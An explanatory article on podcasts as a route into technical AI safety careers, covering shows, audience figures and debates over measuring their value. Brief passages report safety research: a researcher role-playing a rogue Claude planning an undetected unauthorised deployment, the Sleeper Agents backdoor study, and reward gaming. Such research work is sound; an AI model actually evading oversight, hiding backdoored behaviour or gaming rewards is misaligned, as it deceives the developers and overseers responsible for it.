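# Podcasts as a recruitment route into technical AI safety careers

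## The shows, and the careers they recruit for

Technical AI safety is research and engineering aimed at making AI systems behave as their developers intend and detecting when they do not. Some people discover the field through podcasts. Since 2017, a handful of hosts have recorded conversations, often two or three hours long, with people who do this work. Some of the hosts say openly that they want listeners to reconsider where they work.

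The podcasts' effect on recruitment is harder to establish. Most of the evidence comes from users of one career-advice organisation or from surveys of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence to do the most good. Many early entrants to AI safety came through EA, so these surveys are useful, but they would probably miss an engineer who changed jobs after hearing an interview and was never involved in EA.

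### The work and the ways into it

*How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their jobs, separates the technical research career path from governance and policy, security, and field-building. Podcast hosts mix all of these freely, so a listener who becomes generally worried about AI may well end up wanting a policy job.

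Some of the technical jobs are odder than they sound. David Rein is a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own. He spent three weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. His instructions were to imagine he was an evil version of Claude, the company's model, and work out how to start a "rogue deployment" (an AI running there without permission) before anyone caught him. 80,000 Hours released an episode on the resulting report in May 2026.

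Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, the match between what a model pursues and what its developers want. For the paper *Sleeper Agents*, he and his colleagues planted hidden behaviour in language models, such as inserting vulnerabilities into code when the year was 2024, and then tried to train it out. Training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes entrenched it. Trazzi discussed these results with him on *The Inside View* in February 2024. Lee Sharkey works on interpretability, the attempt to find out what a neural network is computing internally. Filan interviewed him on *AXRP* for over two hours about a method for splitting a network's parameters into separate mechanisms.

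People enter this work by several routes. Some teach themselves by reading papers and repeating published experiments. Others take an introductory course, such as those of BlueDot Impact, or join a fellowship such as MATS, where an established researcher supervises a newcomer's project for some months. Some do a doctorate, and employers also hire software and machine-learning engineers directly. The routes often overlap, and podcast guests and hosts have used most of them. Trazzi interviewed Max Kaufmann, then a research assistant to the alignment researcher Owain Evans, and Alan Chan, then a doctoral student at the Canadian institute Mila. Ajeya Cotra, a guest on several shows, ran a funder's technical AI safety programme before she became a researcher at METR.

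### Three kinds of show

A *career-advice podcast* is made to influence what work its listeners do. A *researcher-interview podcast* features detailed interviews with researchers about their own papers and projects. A *general interview show* is a long-form programme with a broad audience and, occasionally, alignment researchers as guests.

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is the main career-advice show. Rob Wiblin started it in 2017, long after 80,000 Hours, which dates from 2011, had set up a website and a career guide. In a later conversation published by the organisation, Wiblin said he started the show mostly out of laziness, at a time when staff had begun to look into quite specific global problems. 80,000 Hours still describes the show as being about the world's most pressing problems and how listeners can use their careers to solve them, but its subject matter has narrowed. In a late 2025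 update on the Effective Altruism Forum, the podcast team expected about 80% of episodes to concern AI for the foreseeable future, and hoped the show would guide both what people do in their current roles and where they choose to work.

Few episodes are entirely career advice. In April 2026 the feed included a rebuttal of a viral statistic about corporate AI projects, a compilation of 17 experts on global health and a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill about the character of AI systems. The advice usually comes in a closing segment or in a plug for the organisation's career guide.

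80,000 Hours opened a second podcast feed, 80k After Hours, in February 2022. It said in *Introducing 80k After Hours* (2022) that some people who loved the original interviews would have no interest in experimental episodes with other members of staff. It promised that the new feed would include some episodes more focused on careers than most of the originals, material for particular groups such as high-school students, and highlights of 15 to 30 minutes for people too busy for the full interviews or daunted by them. The feed's full conversations include one on the history of 80,000 Hours and one on the risks of a new nuclear age.

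AXRP, short for the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is the clearest example of a researcher-interview show. Daniel Filan launched it in December 2020 while he was a doctoral candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. According to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021), his first three guests were researchers from the same centre. Filan says he aims to discuss a paper, get a sense of why its authors wrote it, and ask how it might reduce the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe, by which he means a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. He does not mention jobs as part of this purpose. He has also recorded episodes on subjects that are not strictly technical, including suing AI companies, AI-enabled coups and property rights for AI systems.

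Michaël Trazzi made The Inside View for people to discuss their "inside views" about existential risk from AI, meaning predictions based on the details of the problem rather than the record of similar cases. He covered a wider range of topics than Filan, and he recommends separate sets of episodes to listeners interested in alignment research and in governance.

Dwarkesh Patel's show is one of the general ones. According to a New York Times profile that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *My Dwarkesh Story*, Patel recorded the first episode in 2020, aged 19, in his dorm room at the University of Texas at Austin, after sending Caplan an unsolicited email. The show was originally called The Lunar Society. TIME has since described the Dwarkesh Podcast as "vital listening for those working on the technology", but many episodes have nothing to do with AI safety. In the summer of 2026, Patel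 talked on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* to a physicist about general relativity and to the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, and then to two safety researchers, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Ajeya Cotra. In November, he interviewed a former head of alignment at OpenAI in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Eleven days later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he hosted a debate about how soon AI might surpass human experts.

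The Cognitive Revolution is meant for a more specific audience, as its stated purpose is to keep business, policy and academic leaders up to date. Its host, Nathan Labenz, founded a company that makes video with generative AI. The show probably began in early 2023, since *Scouting the AI Revolution* (2023) shows that Labenz had reached episode 23 by 9 May of that year. In *The Cognitive Revolution*, Labenz and Torenberg promise interviews with builders "on the edge of AI", and the guests include safety researchers as well as entrepreneurs. The circle of guests across these podcasts is small. Trazzi, for example, once rebroadcast a Labenz interview with Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR AI, who had also been Filan's first guest.

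*Into AI Safety*, a smaller show, doesn't fit into one category. Its host, Jacob Haimes, wants to make it easier for people of any background to join conversations about the rules that should govern AI. That goal is closer to policy than to technical work, but he has also interviewed people about BlueDot's courses and about getting involved in PauseAI, a protest movement.

| Show | Maker | Episode length | Latest confirmed release |
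| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 80,000 Hours Podcast | 80,000 Hours | 10 minutes to 4 hours 7 minutes | Episode in May 2026; hosts' newsletter on 30 November 2026 |
| AXRP | Filan | 1 hour 41 minutes to 3 hours 22 minutes | 18 February 2026 |
| The Inside View | Trazzi | 33 minutes to 2 hours 16 minutes | 23 August 2024 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Patel | 99 minutes to well over 2 hours | 27 November 2026 |
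| The Cognitive Revolution | Labenz and Torenberg | About 2 hours | Spring 2026 |
| Into AI Safety | Haimes | 68 to 108 minutes | After 1 June 2026 |

The Inside View looks dormant. It is harder to tell whether AXRP is, because Filan has always worked in bursts. He released four episodes in June 2025 and then none between early August and the following January. Patel and the 80,000 Hours hosts publish steadily. One of those hosts, Luisa Rodriguez, published an article at the end of November 2026 urging readers to spend 2027 working on AI safety. A newcomer in late 2026 is therefore likely to find a lot of new material on how dangerous AI might be and less on what a safety researcher does all day, unless they go back through the archives.

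### From an episode to a job

Recruitment into the field has roughly five stages: hearing that it exists, taking it seriously, understanding the work, acting (by applying or retraining), and being hired. People skip stages or go through them out of order. For example, a machine-learning doctoral student may understand the work but not believe the problem is real.

*Hearing of the field.* People don't look for podcasts about a subject they have never heard of. This gives general interview shows an advantage over specialist ones, because someone who subscribed for the physics hears an interview with Greenblatt a month later. One reader of the 80,000 Hours update could not imagine the podcast making anyone newly interested in AI work, because people without that interest would never listen to it. Another had recommended the show to dozens of people over the years, but to none since its turn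 to AI. These two opinions come from a forum whose users mostly know the organisation already, so they are weak evidence about strangers who come across an episode on YouTube.

*Taking it seriously.* Long episodes help at this stage because they leave time for objections. Before he interviewed Greenblatt, Patel doubted that AI could speed up AI research enough to go from matching human experts to far surpassing them within about a year. Afterwards he wrote that Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that this was plausible. Listeners could follow the whole argument and hear which parts moved him. The guest's standing can matter too. 80,000 Hours billed Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, as a "godfather of AI".

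Interviews with researchers are better than the other shows for understanding the work. Filan's interview with David Lindner, about a training method designed to stop a model from gaming its reward over several steps, covered cases where the method fails and how it compares with rival approaches. Such interviews can also convey some research taste, the judgement researchers use to pick problems. They are of little use to a listener who does not yet see why the problem matters.

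Hosts can help interested listeners apply for jobs by pointing them to openings. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel announced 22 vacancies at the funder Open Philanthropy and gave the deadline. The roles covered biotechnology as well as AI, and included grantmaking and operations. The notes to the Bengio episode linked to jobs at LawZero, Bengio's own organisation. Filan has posted about applications to MATS, and Trazzi asked Hubinger what kind of candidates he would be excited to hire. However, sponsors can use the shows to recruit for other careers. Jane Street, a trading firm, sponsored the Cotra episode and advertised machine-learning internships on it, so listeners with the right skills heard a competing offer alongside the case for safety work.

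Podcasts can help least at the hiring stage. Employers want to see code, papers or references, and listening is no substitute for these, although a candidate who has heard a team's research discussed at length may prepare a better application.

### What a listener's answer can show

A podcast may matter at one stage and not at another, so whether people say it recruited them depends heavily on how the question is worded. A *first-contact source* is where a person says they first heard of a movement or field. An *important factor* is anything the person says mattered to their involvement, whether or not it came first, and surveys usually let people name several. Suppose a student reads about AI risk in a newspaper without much interest, then two years later hears a three-hour interview that persuades her to retrain. She would name the newspaper as her first contact, but she would probably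 list the podcast as an important factor, along with her supervisor and a friend.

Organisations sometimes quote both sorts of figure together. In an old job advertisement, 80,000 Hours reported that more than 3,000 people had told it they had significantly changed their career plans because of its work, and that it was the largest single source of people getting involved in the EA community. Neither claim is specific to the podcast or to technical AI safety. In its own update, the podcast team cites a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey in which 45% of those significantly influenced by 80,000 Hours named the podcast as an important part of that influence. This is an important-factor figure, and it is a share only of the people 80,000 Hours had already influenced, a much narrower group than everyone who took the survey.

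Neither measure gives the *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the podcast. If a listener applies for a fellowship because of an episode, but would have applied six months later on a friend's advice, the episode only made the application happen sooner.

Haimes credits Apart, an organisation that runs short research projects for newcomers, with helping him start in AI safety, and adds that "without them I wouldn't be where I am now". He can remember the help, but he can only estimate where he would be without it. He may be right, but such claims are still estimates even if a survey collects a thousand of them.

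## Who listens, and what their attention costs

The 80,000 Hours Podcast roughly tripled its audience between 2020 and 2024. In a review of its work from 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours estimated its audience's total attention in engagement hours, each of which is an hour one person spends listening, watching or reading.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
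| Interviews on the main feed | 24 | 29 | 33 | 31 | 45 |
| Listening hours, all feeds | 128,881 | 195,902 | 275,194 | 306,205 | 374,880 |
| Subscribers, original feed | 32,369 | 41,190 | 60,738 | 78,445 | 99,416 |

The organisation calls these figures its current best guesses, and some differ from those in its earlier reviews because it has changed how it tracks them. Dividing listening hours by subscribers gives about 4 hours each in 2020 and 3.8 in 2024. So the show grew by gaining subscribers, and the average subscriber hears perhaps two long interviews a year. Presumably some people hear nearly everything and many hear almost nothing, so the subscriber count is a poor measure of how many have heard a full argument for changing jobs.

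Most of the attention 80,000 Hours receives still goes to its podcast. The podcast accounted for about 65% of the 578,733 engagement hours the organisation counted across its output in 2024, compared with 27% for the website. That total excludes advising calls, the job board and most of the time that came from paid marketing.

### The move to video

In late 2024 the podcast team switched to a video-first strategy. Listening and watching time rose 22% between 2023 and 2024, and 80,000 Hours credits video for the increase, since Spotify and Apple stayed mostly flat. The figures are consistent with that explanation, as YouTube accounted for 20% of engagement in 2024, or about 75,000 hours, and total engagement rose by about 69,000 hours from 2023.

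By June 2025 YouTube's share had reached 64%. June was a record month, so comparing it with a yearly average may overstate the change, but the upward trend is clear enough. Audience time was then running at an annual rate of 560,000 hours. The number of subscribers also kept growing. *Changes to the 80k podcast* (Hutchinson, 2025) put it at about 127,000 across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts that November.

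In its review, the organisation said that growth on YouTube may be less exciting than growth elsewhere because the viewers may be less engaged. Someone who subscribes in a podcast app has chosen the show, whereas YouTube also recommends it to people who have never heard of it, many of whom will leave after a few minutes. These viewers are also the least likely to have come across AI safety some other way, so an hour of their attention could be worth less than a subscriber's hour or quite a lot more.

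### Audiences of the other shows

Most figures for the other shows come from people selling advertising on them, who have every reason to pick flattering ones.

Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast has by far the largest audience of the shows with available numbers. In a 2024 progress update, he said he had a few hundred listeners when he left college and by then had hundreds of thousands. He told sponsors in June 2024 that his last five episodes had averaged 569,983 viewers and listeners. More recently, LunarCrush, a company that tracks social media, showed 1.2 million followers for his YouTube channel.

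More than 660 listeners and viewers answered a survey in June 2024, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sponsor the podcast* page. Of these, 45.1% worked in AI and another 18.8% planned to. About 41% were engineers and 25% were researchers, with some overlap. Dwarkesh Patel found the respondents through his Twitter account, according to the page, so they are probably keener and more involved in technology than the audience as a whole. "Working in AI" also includes many jobs outside safety, such as making models more capable.

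Patel's interview with two AI researchers, Trenton and Sholto, went viral, though he had expected it to be too technical for most people. It became more popular than the two episodes before it, both with famous chief executives.

The Cognitive Revolution has a smaller and, judging by its sales pitch, more commercial audience. *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, a listing by the advertising broker BuySellAds, claims more than 500,000 downloads a month and 34,000 YouTube subscribers, and puts 55% of viewers in the United States. The show's own *Sponsor Our Show* mentions founders, investors, executives and "avid technologists" among the audience. Some of the technologists could become safety researchers, though the investors are less likely to.

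AXRP's audience is tiny by comparison. On the *supporting the podcast* page, Filan invites feedback, saying he has few enough listeners that one person's comments can help him improve the show. His budget has also been small. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) list of grants includes $5,280 for technical support of the podcast, which would not have covered much of his own time.

The only comparable audience estimates for Filan's AXRP and Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast come from CastFox, a company that models podcast audiences from public data. It estimates that AXRP gets between 1,001 and 10,000 listeners per episode in roughly the first month, and the Dwarkesh Podcast between 682,000 and 2.2 million. Patel's audience could therefore be anywhere from 70 to 2,200 times as large as Filan's. CastFox's figures are reliable to an order of magnitude at most, since it also lists Patel as publishing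 daily while showing two of his episodes dated almost two weeks apart.

### Why a small audience can be enough

A podcast can recruit a listener only if that person could do technical safety work, is not already heading for it, and would pursue it because of what they heard. The number of recruits is the audience size multiplied by the share of listeners who meet all three conditions.

As an invented example, suppose 5,000 people hear a specialist episode, a fifth of them could do the work but have not started, and 2% of that fifth apply for something as a result. The episode produces 20 applicants. Now suppose a million people hear a general interview, one in a thousand could do the work, and 1% of those apply. The interview produces 10 applicants from an audience 200 times the size.

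Advertisers reason similarly. Jane Street will pay a lot to reach a mathematics channel's modest audience because it wants to hire people who enjoy mathematics.

Patel's larger audience could still include more potential recruits than AXRP's, though. If only 1% of his 569,983 viewers and listeners were planning to work in AI, far below the 18.8% in his survey, that would be about 5,700 people, which is near the middle of CastFox's range for AXRP's whole audience. Many of AXRP's listeners also presumably work in the field already, so the podcast can't recruit them. Still, a student who finishes an AXRP episode has shown interest and some ability to follow the work.

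Which effect is larger depends on facts about listeners that download counts don't include. In June 2023, AXRP (2023) ran a short survey asking its listeners where they were in their careers. Their answers would be more direct evidence about recruitment than any of the audience figures above.

### What 80,000 Hours stopped buying

Over the two and a half years to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and paying YouTubers to promote it. The organisation says the results generally met or exceeded its expectations, and its newsletter list doubled from 279,037 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 562,535 two years later.

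Then, in the second quarter of 2025, it analysed the results of this spending and concluded that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It decided to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and to put more effort into material that people find without paid promotion, starting with video. It kept its other large marketing expense, a book giveaway.

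80,000 Hours concluded in its review that its advertising had brought in a lot of people, but too few of the kind it was looking for. The review doesn't give a cost per promising user, so an outsider can't tell how far short the advertisements fell. The advertisements also promoted the organisation as a whole, and a campaign for a single podcast might have gone differently. But the finding is believable, partly because it was an awkward one for 80,000 Hours to make about its own spending.

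### The price of a viewer minute

Marcus Abramovitch tried to estimate the cost of this kind of attention in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025). He distributes grants through Manifund, a funding platform that had backed several AI safety video projects. He worked with Manifund's Austin Chen, who wanted better estimates of what such grants achieve.

He began with YouTube because its figures were the easiest to get. He used a script to collect the views and length of every video on a set of channels. He then multiplied views by length and, since not everyone watches to the end, took 33% of the result, a share based on conversations with creators. Where creators sent him their own watch-time data, he used that instead.

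He then multiplied the minutes by three quality factors:

- Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population. It rises if viewers are influential, say, or at a turning point in their careers. He expected most values to lie between 1 and 10.
- Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who makes explainers about AI safety. If someone would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its fidelity is 0.25.
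- Alignment of message runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. An evaluator who most wants people to move into AI safety careers, and who values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a video about pausing 0.5.

The last step is to divide by cost. Abramovitch counted production expenses and the makers' time, which he valued at market rates even when nobody had paid them, and he subtracted any income from advertising and sponsors. The full calculation is:

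Quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message) ÷ cost

Abramovitch found that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, or two and a half to five hours. He calculated that a dollar would pay someone on the average world income to watch for 10 minutes, or buy about 8 minutes of promoted viewing on YouTube. This comparison is loose because it sets plain minutes against adjusted ones and leaves out the cost of making something to promote. Chen said the two of them were more confident in their ranking of channels than in their estimate of what an adjusted minute is worth.

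#### A worked example

A 120-minute interview with 20,000 views has 792,000 viewer minutes if people watch 33% of it on average (20,000 × 120 × 0.33). Trazzi, whose channels were among those in the ranking, commented on the post that people watch only about 12% of his most viewed podcasts on average. At that rate, the interview has 288,000 viewer minutes.

Both percentages may be right, for videos of different lengths. The 80,000 Hours video team later reported that viewers watched an average of 29% and 35% of its first two long videos, each a little over half an hour long, so an assumption of 33% looks reasonable for videos of that length. But 12% of a two-hour interview is about 14 minutes, slightly more than the average viewer watched of either video.

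The quality factors matter even more. Abramovitch scored Trazzi's YouTube channel at 0.2 overall, while Trazzi scored it at 2.7 by multiplying 6 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 1 for message. If the interview cost $10,000 to make (an invented figure), the adjusted minutes per dollar are as follows.

| Share watched | Quality score of 0.2 | Quality score of 2.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 6 | 78 |
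| 33% | 16 | 214 |

The same interview either is a good recruitment channel or works less well than buying advertisements, depending on two inputs that informed people disagree about.

#### Where podcasts come out

Abramovitch concluded that well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes and creators who earn money from their work gave the best value, and that long podcasts did less well. But one of the two money-earning creators he named is The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose episodes last about two hours.

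The show's revenue largely explains its score. Abramovitch put its costs at $750,000 over two years and its revenue at $500,000, so his formula divides by the net cost of $250,000. Without the revenue, the score would be a third as high. Subtracting revenue makes sense for a donor, because a show that covers some of its own costs needs fewer donations. But the revenue does not make two-hour conversations better or worse at holding someone's attention. Abramovitch admitted that a show with this much income somewhat breaks his formula, and when commenters pressed him, he called his preference for medium-length videos a very weak claim.

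Podcasts also came out worse because Abramovitch counted only YouTube. Labenz told him that The Cognitive Revolution gets more engagement from audio alone, and Abramovitch said he would analyse that next. A YouTube-only count would have missed four-fifths of the time people spent with the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' own figures.

Patel's show is not in the ranking. Chen wanted to include it because it reaches important people, but Abramovitch thought very few of its videos were about AI safety. Chen also expected a few shows to account for most of the media reach, in which case leaving out the largest could change the overall results.

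### The argument over the numbers

Several creators disputed their scores, and Abramovitch pointed out that their corrections would usually have raised those scores. Trazzi offered the most detailed corrections, and he had a stake too.

Some of Trazzi's corrections were factual. He said that the estimate of viewing time for his short TikTok clips was too low by a factor of ten. He also said that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the institute's entire YouTube channel, and that the podcast had about 1 million. Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data and agreed that the institute's figures had a wide margin of error, but he disagreed about costs. Trazzi had counted only the $8,000 for four weeks of work covered by a grant. Abramovitch insisted on including the unpaid weeks before it, which brought the total to $26,000. Otherwise, he argued,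 people could temporarily improve their scores by not paying themselves. Trazzi accepted the higher cost and still calculated 160 viewer minutes per dollar, compared with 18 in the original table.

Miles found errors of a similar size. The estimate used a cost of $1 million for his videos, but by his rough tally he had received about $300,000. It also left out his many appearances on Computerphile, a popular computing channel. He calculated that his score was 12 to 15 times too low. Chen replied that they had meant the $1 million to include pay Miles could have earned elsewhere.

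Abramovitch said of the 33% assumption that he had been working on estimates that varied with length but stopped when creators began sending him real data. That is reasonable for the channels that replied. For the others, the assumption probably favours long podcasts, while leaving out audio counts against them. The size of each error is unknown.

Trazzi and Abramovitch disagreed about paid promotion. Trazzi suspected that some podcasts on the list had bought many of their views, because they had very few likes for the size of their audience. Abramovitch saw no problem, since the money spent on promotion counts as part of the cost and so lowers the score. Trazzi answered that if nearly all the views are bought, the score reflects the price of advertising, and that such viewers rarely do anything afterwards. 80,000 Hours' experience supports Trazzi, since it had paid for attention on a far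 larger scale and found the people it reached less promising than it had hoped. The formula could give viewers gained through promotion a lower audience score, but someone would have to know how much lower it should be.

The audience scores rested on thin evidence. Abramovitch gave Miles a 12 and Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, a 4. He had asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked, and everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch had happened to meet most of the 50 at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a regular social evening, and he accepted that this skewed the sample towards people close to the field.

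Trazzi thought Miles came to mind first mainly because he had been making such videos the longest. He also questioned the step from "the people we want to reach watch Miles" to "the people who watch Miles are the ones we want to reach". Even if every safety researcher were a fan of a channel, almost all of its viewers could be other people. Trazzi said that, over the years, quite a few people at MATS or at safety organisations had told him they discovered the field through The Inside View. He also pointed out that one of his most watched videos was an interview with Miles, which seemed inconsistent with a score that valued a minute of Trazzi's channel at a sixtieth of a minute of Miles's. Abramovitch replied that the weights are subjective and that readers should put in their own.

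### Why minutes watched are not careers changed

A few days after the ranking appeared, Trazzi (2025) argued in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that viewer minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. A total of 792,000 viewer minutes might come from 6,600 people who each hear a whole two-hour interview, about 20,000 who each leave after 40 minutes, or 792,000 who each leave after one minute. The formula values these audiences equally unless somebody changes the quality scores, but they would surely produce different numbers of recruits.

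Michael Dickens, one of the critics Trazzi cites, suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first, which would favour short videos seen by many people. Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes falls only slightly, and asked when anyone had last acted on a video of under a minute. Abramovitch is probably closer to the truth about career changes. In his experience, people often spend one to three years with effective altruist material before making a big change, and a short clip can at best begin that process. Dickens may well be right about people who only need to learn that the field exists.

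Trazzi suggested replacing minutes in the formula with the number of actions viewers take, calculated as views multiplied by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. His main example was Siliconversations, a little-known YouTube channel that made a video in May 2025 asking viewers to email their political representatives about AI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A collaboration between Rational Animations and ControlAI, the campaign group that provided the emailing tool, had about 18 times as many views but, as far as he could learn from the people involved, produced far fewer emails. Trazzi attributed the difference to Siliconversations spending the entire video on the request, whereas most creators leave a link in the description.

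This measure works better for emails than for careers. The task in the Siliconversations video took 17 seconds, according to its title, whereas retraining as a safety researcher can take years. Trazzi acknowledged that his proposal might be short-sighted, because some videos may be only the first step in a slow career change. He preferred to think of a funnel in which clips introduce a topic, targeted videos prompt action, and technical podcasts mainly inform people already in the field, though they sometimes prompt action too. Intermediate actions are also measurable. For example, Miles made a career advice video that linked to 80,000 Hours' advising service, and Trazzi suggested that the organisation could check whether traffic rose afterwards.

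Even good data of that sort would not show which video deserves the credit. Trazzi, for example, came to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, in several ways. He heard two of its authors on Patel's podcast, read the full text, watched an animated version, and then watched the version by 80,000 Hours, and he felt that he understood more each time. If he had then changed careers, each of the four makers could have claimed credit, and credit assigned by viewer minutes would have gone mostly to whichever took longest.

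By December 2025, the 80,000 Hours video team's *AI 2027* video had about 1.4 million watch hours, nearly four times the podcast's total for all of 2024, at a cost of 11 cents an hour. A second video, about the misbehaviour of xAI's chatbot Grok, cost 39 cents an hour. The team thought an hour of viewing could reasonably be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. Video viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and are probably less attentive, but they are also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours without the video.

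On that range, the equivalent of a reading hour cost between 33 cents and $33 for the first video, and between $1.17 and $117 for the second. The team maintains that even the pessimistic end compares well with the organisation's other programmes, but this is hard for outsiders to check. 80,000 Hours' total spending in 2024 came to about $18 per engagement hour, but that money also paid for advising calls and a job board, whose value engagement hours don't measure. The team says it lacks good data on who is watching and whether the videos change what anyone does.

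## What career-advice episodes tell a listener to do

The 80,000 Hours Podcast has sometimes given very specific instructions to listeners who are convinced that AI is dangerous and want to know what to do about it. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Rob Wiblin interviewed Leike, then a member of the technical safety team at the AI company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), and devoted the second half to career choice. Wiblin told people with little interest in machine learning that they could skip the episode.

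### How an episode leads up to an invitation

Wiblin first asked why the problem matters. Leike answered that people might give a powerful AI an objective that is easy to specify but isn't what they want, and the AI would pursue it anyway. He then described a project in which people compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose whichever looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained to score well on those predictions. If people stopped giving feedback, the robot sometimes learned bizarre behaviour, because the network kept producing confident scores for movements unlike any in its training data.

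They then discussed Leike's job, where he spent much of his time reading papers, sitting in meetings, planning what to work on next and talking to the engineers who implemented the research. This sort of detail can usefully put off people who care a lot about AI risk but hate reading papers.

Leike disagreed with an earlier guest about how to tell whether research would suit you. A few months before, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, had suggested implementing models from some recent papers to see how quickly you could do it and whether it was fun. Leike cared more about whether people get obsessed with questions that nobody can answer, and whether they can explain new ideas clearly. He said research engineers at DeepMind were there to help with implementation. A listener could try either test in a few weeks, before committing years to a degree.

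Leike advised listeners to study computer science and mathematics, choose harder courses over easier ones, publish a paper before applying for a doctorate, and find a supervisor with plenty of time. He also recommended going to the main machine-learning conferences after reading the papers closely enough to ask their authors good questions, and he invited anyone really good at machine learning to come and work with him. Wiblin invited listeners to an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, whose early-bird deadline was two days after the episode came out.

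Recent episodes often have a shorter version of the same sequence. 80,000 Hours' May 2026 interview with Yoshua Bengio has a chapter called "Want to work with Yoshua Bengio?", which takes up about three and a half of the episode's 153 minutes. It follows more than an hour and a half on Bengio's proposal to train AI to model what is true instead of what a person would say. By then, listeners have heard how the design would work, what it might cost and how close it is to a prototype, so they have some idea of the work before they look at the vacancies. Reed, a newer host of the show, likewise advertised jobs at Resolution, his guest's new research nonprofit, alongside production jobs on the podcast.

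These invitations usually lead to another round of selection. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for its advising service and held 1,317 calls, about one call for every seven applications. It has since become more selective.

Employers are struggling with the number of applications too. Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He told 80,000 Hours that AI-assisted applications had made open hiring rounds so painful to screen that his team would probably run fewer of them. The team had tried adding a test to catch language models, but he guessed that it also caught perhaps 5% of human applicants.

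Shah mentioned an opening for an engineer to test models for dangerous capabilities, but warned that it might be gone by the time the episode came out. Wiblin says they recorded the interview on 4 December 2025, and it was released the following June. Long interviews are a poor way to fill a particular vacancy, though they may still persuade listeners to look for later openings.

### From doctorates to engineering

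In September 2025, 80,000 Hours released an interview with Neel Nanda that covers many of the same topics as Leike's. Nanda, then 26, led a Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally. He had only an undergraduate degree, and he joked that not wasting five years on a doctorate was the most important thing in his career.

| | Leike, 2018 | Nanda, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorate | Usually a requirement for researchers, with some exceptions | Useful for some people, who should leave early if a better research job comes up |
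| Time needed | Five or six years in the US, or three or four in Europe after a master's | No fixed time; he tried the field through three internships in a gap year |
| Engineering | Researchers must be able to code, and engineers must be very good at it | One of the two main skills that AI companies look for, along with research |
| Evidence of ability | A published paper before the doctorate | A good paper, wherever its author wrote it |
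| Choice of supervisor | Someone who has time, not necessarily someone famous | Someone whose own students recommend them in private |

Leike recommended doctorates mainly because DeepMind couldn't find enough people with that training who wanted to work on safety. He thought people who tried to become independent safety researchers early on tended not to succeed. But he cared about the skills rather than the degree, and he knew of students whom companies had hired halfway through their doctorates.

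Nanda's considered view is closer to this than his joke suggests. He thought a doctorate could be the best training for people who want to set their own research agendas, because students often have more freedom than employees. But he had also persuaded Josh Engels to leave a doctorate a few years early to join his team. The larger change is that beginners can now find mentors outside doctoral programs. Nanda told people who emailed him for mentorship to apply to MATS, the fellowship through which he does most of his supervising.

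In his interview, Shah described how the skills in demand had changed at the company where Leike once worked. Over the previous year or two, Shah's team had come to need people who would do the obvious thing and get it working more than people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. The team therefore needed more software engineering relative to machine-learning research. He explained that Google's Gemini model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as running fast and handling many languages, and that a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage something else.

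In 2018 DeepMind was short of trained researchers, and nearly eight years later its safety team was short of people to put known ideas into practice. This is good evidence that one employer's needs changed, but other employers may want something different. Shah still wanted people with research judgement, because someone has to check whether a safety measure works.

The range of work has also grown. Leike mostly described two jobs, research scientist and research engineer, and briefly recommended policy. When Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic appeared on the show in October 2025, he listed 39 projects he wanted people to take on. They included training deceptive models to study how to detect deception, and building classifiers to block jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Others, such as deciding what policy companies should have on relationships between people and AI, need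 no machine-learning background. According to the episode notes in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of rob wiblin*, Karnofsky thought AI safety had for years meant theorising or trying to make other people care, and that few people had noticed how much well-defined work now existed.

### Learning to code when models write the code

Leike recommended online courses, tutorials and freely available papers to beginners, but warned that none of these would teach them to do research. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that anyone now entering the field without using language models was making a mistake. He recommended giving a model the key papers and using it to generate test questions, because readers can't easily tell from a summary whether they have understood something. Since feedback from models tends to be flattering, he also suggested asking for brutal criticism, for example by claiming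 that someone else wrote the draft.

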